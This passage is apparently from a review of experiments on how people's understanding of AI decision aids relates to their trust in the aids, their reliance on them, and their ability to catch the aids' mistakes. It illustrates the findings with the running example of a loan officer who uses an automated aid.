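### Relying on one's own notes

People can put useful knowledge into words if the pattern is easier to describe. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, showed participants records of 11 imaginary machines, each with two lights and a sound. Each record listed 27 runs of the machine. Participants could take notes as they studied the records, but then had to predict the sound from the lights using only their notes and memory.

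Participants' predictions were right 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and because the machines were partly random, even a perfect understanding would have given only 83%. Participants' predictions matched the best rule in 61% of cases, much higher than Kendall and Oprea's 41%, though the two experiments set different standards for success. Fréchette and colleagues point out that each output in the letter task could depend on what had happened earlier, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

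The most common mistake, in 26% of all cases, was to make predictions that didn't depend on the lights at all. In another 13%, people used the lights in the wrong way, most often with machines that made it easy to infer too much. In these machines, the red light tended to go with the sound, and the blue light tended to go with the red one. Blue therefore seemed to go with the sound too, and the typical mistake was to use it even though it adds nothing for anyone who can see the red light.

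This mistake usually did little harm, because people still predicted accurately for the most common combinations of lights. Someone who writes "red matters and blue matters" may therefore predict almost as well as someone who writes "only red matters", and has stated twice as many inferences, but understands the machine less. Fréchette and colleagues revealed deeper understanding by hiding the red light. Many of the people who had correctly ignored blue then began to use it, so they must have noticed how the two lights were connected.

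### Asking people how well they understand

The easiest measure is to ask people to rate their own understanding, but Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002) that people can overrate it. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, then to write a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked, and then to rate themselves again. The ratings fell, and many people were surprised by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films or the steps in a recipe.

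Their explanation is partly that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal about it, and may wrongly assume that she would know this without looking. People overrated themselves most on devices with a high proportion of visible parts. An opaque aid has no visible parts, so officers might be less prone to this error. Experiments on zips and toilets can't show whether they are, or whether they instead confuse being familiar with the aid's verdicts with knowing how it reaches them.

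People's ratings of their own understanding also depend on when they are asked. If Ruth rates her understanding before she writes anything, she may give herself six out of seven. If she has just tried to explain why the aid approved a man who owes 50% of his income, she may give herself three. If an experimenter asks only one of two groups to explain the aid before comparing their self-ratings, explaining could seem to reduce understanding when it has only reduced overconfidence.

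### When the measures agree and when they clash

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) found that several measures improved together. Participants watched videos of a test car behaving oddly. In one, the car stopped beside a traffic cone because its planning software had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle ahead. The safety driver had thought the cone was the cause, but the car stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone.

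Nine of the company's drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public judged possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something were different, and explained their prediction in writing. They then watched the video again with a display of the concepts the software was using, and answered the same questions. The language model GPT-5 judged which of each person's two explanations was closer to the truth.

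Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts got better at identifying the reason for the car's behaviour. Those who improved at this also tended to improve at predicting. Non-experts who wrote better explanations also tended to make better predictions, but among the experts this relationship fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

This agreement is encouraging, but the display may have produced much of it. The display showed people almost explicitly that the car had detected a stopped vehicle, and anyone who believed this could pick the right reason, write it down and deduce that removing the cone would make no difference. People who have to infer a rule for themselves may learn it one piece at a time, so the measures could easily diverge.

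In a second experiment, with 100 people, the display raised scores for surprising events by 1.29 standard deviations on questions about what the car was detecting, by 1.00 on why it was acting as it did, and by 0.61 on what it would do if the situation changed. People seem to have lost some of the benefit at each step from seeing what the software had detected to working out what it would do. A researcher who asked only what the car had detected would have overestimated how well people could anticipate its actions.

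A more serious conflict appears between predicting a system and making decisions with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It was right 75% of the time, and it explained its answers by either showing four similar plates or listing the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers. Another group made their own decisions about the food, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

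| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two kinds of explanation seemed equally good in the prediction test, but when people were making decisions, they caught the AI's mistakes much more often if they could see similar plates. Yet they rated their understanding about the same with either kind of explanation, and they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

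They suggest that a prediction test forces people to think about the AI, whereas someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the advice. That seems plausible, but people predicting the AI's answer were also told the plate's true fat content, while people making decisions had to judge it themselves, and pictures of similar plates may simply have helped them do so. Either way, a prediction test measures what people can work out about a system when they have to, which may be more than they use at work.

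Asking people to talk can also change what they do. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while they made the same decisions about food. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, although most of the people who made these decisions online had preferred the list of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants consider the explanations more carefully. The difference could also be due to who took part, since the group was small and mostly graduate students. But the difference fits Berry and Broadbent's finding that talking through the task helped people use what they had been taught.

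Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others collected popular beliefs about a whole class of systems, for which there may be no single true rule to grade against. If an inference instruction helps in one experiment but not in another, the experiments may therefore have measured different things.

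An experimenter who uses several measures on the loan officers has to order them carefully, because each one can affect the next. The experimenter should record ordinary decisions first, before anything draws attention to the aid's rule. The officers could then predict new verdicts, without feedback so that the test doesn't teach them the rule, and afterward describe the rule in their own words. Specific questions, such as whether time in the job matters, should come last, because they would reveal the half of the rule Ruth had missed.

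## Experiments that measure understanding together with trust and reliance

A loan officer who learns the rule her automated aid follows may trust the aid more, or may get better at overruling it. Either change can happen without the other, so an experiment has to measure understanding, trust and reliance separately.

Most experiments that measure understanding together with trust and reliance give participants a rule or an explanation, so participants infer little for themselves. Such experiments can show whether people use correct knowledge once they have it. If officers who have read the rule in a manual still let the aid turn away doctors, knowing the rule isn't enough to make people overrule the aid. These experiments show less about how working out a rule affects trust. An officer who infers the rule may get it wrong, has probably seen the aid make mistakes along the way, and may feel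 differently about the aid because of the effort. A bank that publishes its rule also appears to have nothing to hide, which could raise trust whatever the rule is.

### Knowing how a system works and missing its mistakes

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students at first expected the aid to do well, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Knowing a general reason for mistakes isn't enough to predict how many to expect or which photographs to check again, so it can increase trust in a bad aid as well as a good one.

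*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether knowing a system's exact rule is useful to people. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight features. Within each group, half could see the weights and half saw only the final price. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same price for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

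For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were.

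The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't, even though the weights were enough to predict them. A model that adds a fixed sum for every bathroom will overprice a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. A loan officer has to make the same kind of deduction to predict the aid's mistakes about doctors from its rule.

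The later experiments suggest that people had failed to notice that the apartments were odd. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and this almost eliminated the harm from seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had overloaded people. They went back to the first two experiments and found support for this, since people who could see all eight weights had done worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices. But even with the message, people who saw the weights were no better at catching mistakes than those who knew nothing about the model's workings.

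Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model proposed continuations of the text and the program filtered them before showing them. The researchers had the model, GPT-3.5, put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions, so its quality matters little here, even though it is now obsolete.

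People who watched the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked. However, they accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and their letters contained more errors for their length, by 0.67 standard deviations. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were about equally relevant and clear.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant led people to trust it too much, but they didn't ask participants to rate their trust. The closest evidence is that people who watched the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing several ratings at once. Only 42% of that group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that native language affected how many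 faulty suggestions people accepted, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by people who didn't.

The program chose at random which suggestions would be faulty, so the longer video couldn't have helped people predict which ones were. They had to read each suggestion carefully, and hearing about a filter may even have led some of them to think the program had already removed the bad ones. So the experiment suggests that knowing how a system works doesn't make people vigilant, and may make them less so. It doesn't test whether knowing a system's error boundary helps them.

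### Following advice more often

An explanation can also make people rely on a system more without helping them predict it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. They tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different prediction. A point counterfactual gives one value, for example that the AI would have predicted €50,000 less if the house had 110 square metres of living space instead of 130. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 105 to 115 square metres. Each participant saw one of these two kinds, a score for the importance of each feature, or no explanation.

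The experiment had three parts:

- For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction with any explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned what it was.
- For another 20, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either, and then received feedback on both.
- For the last 30, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, without seeing the AI's estimate first. For half of these houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

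In the first part, people who saw interval counterfactuals estimated prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. They were no better at predicting the AI's output in the second part. In the third part they chose the AI more often, but only for houses with no hidden features. The other two kinds of explanation made no significant difference to any of these results.

Röber and colleagues treat the better price estimates as a sign of understanding, but people could also have improved their estimates just by staying closer to the AI's figure, which was on the screen. The second part tested understanding more directly and found no benefit. The extra reliance may still have been sensible, since people generally made larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether people relied on it more when it was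 more accurate.

The group without explanations had to infer the AI's habits from its predictions and the feedback, much as a loan officer would. By the second part, the experiment found no clear difference in how well this group and the groups with explanations predicted the AI. The group without explanations may have inferred as much as the others learned from the explanations, or no group may have learned much, and comparing the groups can't show which.

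Telling people what a system takes into account may matter most when its advice seems to break a rule they know. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*, students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with advice from an aid called Caskade. They had learned that a ship in their position should normally turn right and pass behind the other one. But sometimes turning left was better, and the aid advised it. Before they started, the students read that the aid took into account safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation.

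In the first experiment, when the aid correctly advised turning left, the 72 students followed the advice 61% of the time. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the figure was 48%. Pharmer and colleagues argue that students who know the aid takes the navigation rule into account assume there is a good reason when it advises breaking the rule. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different groups of students using different versions of the aid. The earlier version ignored the navigation rules, so the increase could have come from the new algorithm, the explanation or differences between the students.

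These students also hardly distinguished good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the aid's correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice, although the second figure comes from only four trials per student. The researchers did not test what anyone understood about the aid, so the experiment shows the effect of an explanation, not necessarily of understanding.

In a second experiment, with 56 students, half also saw the aid's confidence scores. This made no measurable difference to their trust, how often they followed the aid or how safely they steered. The scores may have been too similar across problems to be useful. On the easiest problems the aid was always right but showed 75% to 80% confidence, while on the hardest it was right 59% of the time and showed 65% to 69%. Even so, students in both groups followed it less on the hardest problems (64%) than on the easiest (81%). Pharmer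 and colleagues attribute this to falling trust, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that it varied between problems.

Students who trusted the aid more did tend to follow it more, with a correlation of 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 for students who saw the confidence scores and 0.67 for those who didn't. The squared correlations show that trust was associated with 20%, 35% and 45% of the variation in behaviour, so most of the variation had other sources. The link is still stronger than in earlier research, since a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. The timing of the questionnaire may have strengthened the link, because students who had just followed the aid thirty times may have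 concluded that they must trust it.

Even a strong correlation between trust and reliance wouldn't show that trust leads people to rely on an aid appropriately. A student who trusts the aid completely and always follows its advice strengthens the correlation, but she also follows the advice when it's wrong.

### Feeling that one understands

People's trust in a system is more closely related to how well they feel they understand it. In Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at seven charts meant to explain an AI's predictions, such as a heatmap showing where a circuit board looked faulty. They saw each chart once alone and once with a plain-language explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The explanations raised felt understanding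 by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which divides the gain in trust into a part that goes along with felt understanding and a part that doesn't:

gain in trust = a × b + c′ = 0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016 ≈ 0.255

Here a is the average gain in felt understanding, b is the extra trust that goes with each extra point of felt understanding, and c′ is the rest of the gain in trust. The product a × b is 0.239, so almost all of the gain in trust went along with a gain in felt understanding. A smaller study in October 2025, which used explanations from the older model GPT-4o, gave much the same result.

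The experiment doesn't show that understanding an AI makes people trust it, because nobody tested what the participants understood. Participants who confidently misread the heatmap would count as understanding it, unlike those who read it correctly but had doubts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have created only an illusion of understanding.

The analysis also doesn't show that felt understanding causes trust. The researchers controlled who saw an explanation and when, but they couldn't control who felt that they understood the model. Someone who finds a prediction convincing may conclude from this that she understands the model. Swapping the two ratings in the same calculation gives a rough estimate, based on the published figures, that 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in felt understanding was associated with trust. The data are therefore almost as consistent with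 trust causing felt understanding as with the reverse.

The explanations could also have raised both ratings separately. People given the circuit board explanation read that similar heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a good reason to trust the system even if they learned nothing about how it works. A fairer test would give some people a true explanation and others an equally fluent false one, then ask everyone to predict what the AI would do. If trust rose as much in both groups, the increase would have to come from something other than real understanding.

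### When a user's theory fails

Users often have a theory about a system before anyone explains it, and the explanation may contradict their theory. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied this with a program called the E-meter. Users wrote about an experience, and a gauge showed how positive or negative the program rated their feelings. The program added up scores for individual words, based on 600 words that had best predicted people's moods in an earlier project. Its ratings were typically wrong by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

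One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word to show how the program had interpreted it. The colours made some users think the program more accurate and others think it less accurate. Springer and Whittaker found that the effect depended on whether the gauge had matched what users expected. If it surprised them, or they had no idea how the program worked, the colours helped them make sense of it. But if they already had a theory and the gauge seemed right, the colours drew their attention to flaws they would otherwise have missed.

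Suppose a woman writes, "I was dreading the exam, but it went fine." The gauge ends up mildly positive, and she concludes that the program has understood her story. Then she sees "dreading" in red and "fine" in green, and realises that the program only counts words. She no longer has her original reason to believe the gauge, even though its reading hasn't changed. Springer and Whittaker add that in conversation people expect an explanation only when something is wrong, so an unrequested explanation can itself suggest a problem.

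Her loss of confidence may be reasonable. A program that counts words will probably misread sarcasm, so she is right to rely on it less for sarcastic entries. But if she dismisses the program altogether, she may be worse off than when she had the wrong theory, because the program still gets many entries roughly right.

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports a similar result from an online course in which students graded each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. But giving them even more information reduced their trust again.

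A failed expectation can also be useful, because it may be the only sign that a system has made a mistake. In Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 218 people rated six job applicants after seeing each applicant's CV and a suitability score from a program. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants reported how much they had expected the score and how much they trusted the program. The researchers collected the data in 2022 using scores they had made up, so the results don't depend on what AI could do at the time.

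| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the program (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Gap between the person's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Participants moved further away from the wrong scores, as they should have. In a mediation analysis, failed expectations accounted for all of the effect of wrong scores on trust but only about 43% of the effect on ratings (5.32 of 12.29 points). The researchers measured failed expectations but couldn't control them, as with felt understanding in the study by Truss and colleagues. Participants also rated the applicant before saying whether they had expected the score, so some may have called it unexpected because they had just disagreed with it.

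Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. Hunsicker and colleagues hoped that the charts would expose the mistakes. One applicant's chart, for example, showed that his final grade had counted heavily against him, although his CV showed that it was above average. But participants who saw the charts were no more surprised by the wrong scores than those who didn't, and their own ratings were closer to those scores.

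The charts raised people's felt understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but had no measurable effect on how much they said they trusted the program. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the charts' harmful effect on people's ratings of applicants. The result also doesn't fit well with the idea that people trust a system more whenever they feel they understand it better.

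Telling people about a system's limits at the outset is one way to prevent their expectations from failing. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in the UK, using an AI that checked photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Some participants learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal. Others saw only examples of its predictions, or no examples. Each person then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

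Learning about the AI's limits changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples. It did not measurably change their overall trust in the AI after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI in general. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions also made no clear difference. People's trust did not get closer to the AI's real accuracy over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right.

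Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned in a briefing beforehand, but how much more depends on the measure. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in people's ratings of their trust in individual predictions, and the briefing accounted for a further 5.4%. The difference was large, roughly 31% to 3%, only for the gap between trust and the AI's actual performance on those cases. That gap can change with the cases even if trust stays the same. Someone who always answers 70% will be 3 points off if the AI gets 10 of its 15 cases right, and 17 points off if it gets 13 right.

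People may also not distinguish between the qualities researchers ask them to rate. The three ratings of each prediction, for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants treated them as nearly the same question. If people also fail to separate understanding from trust, questionnaires will tend to exaggerate how closely the two are related.

### Which links hold

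The table shows what seven of these experiments measured.

| Experiment | Understanding | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Tested | Only as confidence in each prediction | On good and bad predictions |
| Rismani and colleagues | Tested | Not measured | On good and faulty suggestions |
| Röber and colleagues | Tested | Not rated | Overall only |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Not measured | Rated | On right and wrong advice |
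| Hunsicker and colleagues | Felt | Rated | On accurate and inaccurate scores |
| Truss and colleagues | Felt | Rated | Not measured |
| Ventura and colleagues | Felt | Rated | Not measured |

Felt understanding and trust often rise together, but the job-applicant experiment shows that an explanation can raise one without changing the other. It is also the only one of the seven experiments to measure both felt understanding and reliance. The explanations that made people feel they understood more also kept them closer to the system's wrong scores. So if a loan officer feels she understands her automated aid, that is no reason to expect her to catch its mistakes.

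Almost no experiments have tested whether people who understand a system trust it more. Of those described here, only Linja's driving experiment both tested understanding and asked for an ordinary trust rating. Trust fell as students learned about the car's faults, but they were also watching it fail. There may be no general answer, because a system's rule can be reassuring or alarming. For example, an officer who discovers that her aid penalises certain postcodes may never trust it again, however well she understands it.

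How well people understand a system, as measured by tests, is less closely linked to appropriate reliance than designers might hope. People who could best predict the apartment model's output were no better at catching its mistakes, and people who knew more about the writing assistant let more errors through. In both cases, participants had learned how the system produced its output but not where it would go wrong. The link looks stronger when people know which cases the system gets wrong. Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game did not need to know how Marvin worked to learn when to overrule it.

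This could favour people who infer the rule themselves by watching for mistakes, because they would learn the error boundary directly. Someone who has only read the rule still has to deduce where it will fail. So does an officer who studies only the verdicts and never learns who repaid, and her version of the rule might also be wrong. None of these experiments compared people who inferred a rule with people who were given the same rule, so they can't show which group would rely on the aid more appropriately.

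## Experiments that make users think harder about the system or its advice

A loan officer who works out her automated aid's rule learns something about the aid, but the effort of working it out could also change how much she trusts it. Researchers have used delays, questions, warnings and financial incentives to make people think harder, mostly to see whether they would still accept wrong advice.

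### What effort might do to trust

Studying the verdicts closely could lower the officer's trust in the aid, either because she notices its mistakes or because the work is tedious and she blames the aid for it. It could also raise her trust, because people sometimes value a thing more because they worked for it (effort justification). Or her reliance on the aid might change while her trust stays the same.

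| What effort does | Trust | Following wrong advice | Following right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes errors | Falls, but only if there are errors to notice | Less | About the same, or slightly less |
| Annoys people | Falls even if the aid is faultless | Less | Less |
| Makes people value the aid | Rises, whatever they find | More | More |
| Only improves checking | Stays the same | Less | About the same |

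An experiment has to include both correct and incorrect advice, because a user who simply dislikes the aid will overrule more of both.

Someone who reviews applications with an automated aid can try to learn the aid's general rule or check a single verdict. If learning the rule takes ten hours and then saves two minutes per file, the reviewer recovers the time after 300 files. Checking one verdict takes much less time but has to be repeated for the next applicant. Nearly all the experiments that assign people extra effort concern checking, and none seem to directly test instructing people to infer the rule.

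### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about three meals in four. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

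Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three further designs held the suggestion back:

- People saw it only if they pressed a button.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message told them the AI was processing the image.

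Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, because they are supposed to force people to think before they accept an answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
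| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Holding the suggestion back reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, with no measurable difference between the three ways of doing it. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, they did no better than people who saw the suggestion at once. If the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice at once, and about 67% when it was held back. This rough calculation suggests that the designs made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

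It isn't clear that holding back the advice made people think harder about it. They found the task no more difficult than did people who saw the suggestion at once. People who never pressed the button to see the suggestion couldn't be misled by it, and people who chose first may simply have stuck to their choice. The experiment shows that holding advice back reduces over-reliance, but it gives less support to the idea that analysing the advice causes the reduction.

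The small fall in trust could be due to chance. However, Buçinca and colleagues also split people by their need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the suggestion was held back, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 among people who scored high and stayed at 3.93 among those who scored low.

Two of the accounts could explain why ratings fell among people who like thinking. These people caught more of the AI's errors, which may have lowered their opinion of it. But they also found the held-back designs more complex and liked them less, so annoyance could also explain the lower ratings. A version of the experiment with a faultless AI would have separated the two explanations.

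Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced thinking mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, but they don't report a direct test of whether these people benefit more than others. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest. The second fall wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to replace. Their success rates rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The benefit looks more unequal when people also had to choose the best replacement, where the gains were nine and three percentage points respectively.

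### When checking is worth the trouble

People may accept wrong advice because checking it costs more than it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, though not necessarily consciously. A simple version of the calculation, for someone who would otherwise accept the advice, is:

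gain from checking = chance that the advice is wrong × value of a right answer

This assumes that checking always reveals the right answer. If the gain is larger than the cost of the effort, checking is worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, and sometimes highlighted the path to it. If the exit was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

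The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. It made no measurable difference in medium-sized mazes either. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because solving one alone is slow but following the highlighted path is fairly quick.

When the AI gave its path as a harder-to-use list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong advice more often than when it highlighted the path, and about as often as when they had no explanation. In a version that was easier to use, the line marking the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people don't follow a machine when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

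The researchers also varied the reward in a study of 114 people working on the largest mazes. Each person could earn a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants over-relied on the AI less when the bonus was 50 cents. If a participant expected the AI to be wrong one time in five, checking would gain her 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average with the large bonus and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents with the small one. The studies' usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 10 cents is worth half a minute of checking and 0.2 cents is worth about half a second.

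In the last study, people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving one with an explanation too. The computer kept adjusting the lower payment to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up more when the explanation saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more credits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

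These results are consistent with effort changing reliance without changing trust, but they don't test this. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", not stating its accuracy, and giving no feedback during the main task. This let them attribute changes in over-reliance to the effort and benefits of checking, but it also removed the feedback that would normally lower trust among people who check a system's answers.

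On this account, forced thinking may also work because a 30-second wait takes away some of the speed that makes accepting advice attractive. The account also implies that designers could do more by making mistakes easier to see than by making people wait. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides some support. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggestions that might be wrong. Some saw only part of the explanation for each suggestion, so that they would work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the full one.

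A maze, however, is unusually easy to check. If the loan aid's stated reason for declining an applicant is that she owes 50% of her income, the officer can confirm the figure in seconds. This shows that the aid applied its rule correctly, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

This may be why forced thinking doesn't always help with harder judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forced-thinking designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Nobody can look up whether a patient will become violent, so extra thought may have given people little new evidence.

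### Asking what the system assumed

Some prompts focus people's effort on the system's reasoning, which brings them closer to inferring a rule. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, people saw an AI's step-by-step plan and the draft it produced. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans, such as a missing essential step, and each mistake carried over into the draft.

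Before giving their final opinion of the work, one group had to choose a step and infer what the AI might have assumed in including it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People asked to infer assumptions missed the fewest planted mistakes, and people asked what-if questions about what might change missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question was better than none. Users nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

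A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. In the adjusted results, people who inferred assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate opinion, although they were the most accurate group in the raw figures. People also judged the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, again the reverse of the raw figures. The analysis may have counted inaccurate opinions where it should have counted accurate ones. If so, asking about assumptions more than doubled the odds of an accurate opinion, which would be good evidence for that prompt.

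Even a clear benefit wouldn't show that people had learned the AI's general rule, because they answered questions about one plan at a time. A person could notice that a plan lacked a step without being able to predict the AI's next plan. The loan officer would be doing something similar if she asked what the aid had assumed about a particular doctor.

### Slowing people down

Forced thinking could be more useful if it came only when people were likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with people answering science questions. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then with a simulated AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

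People's trust in the AI predicted which mistakes they would make next. In one part of the research, doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added delays to the science task. Whenever a person's trust was above 8, the program showed the AI's advice, asked the person to consider it carefully, and made them wait 10 seconds before deciding. This reduced over-reliance and made people's final answers more accurate. Whenever trust was below 5, the program displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before showing the advice. This did little to help people accept correct advice.

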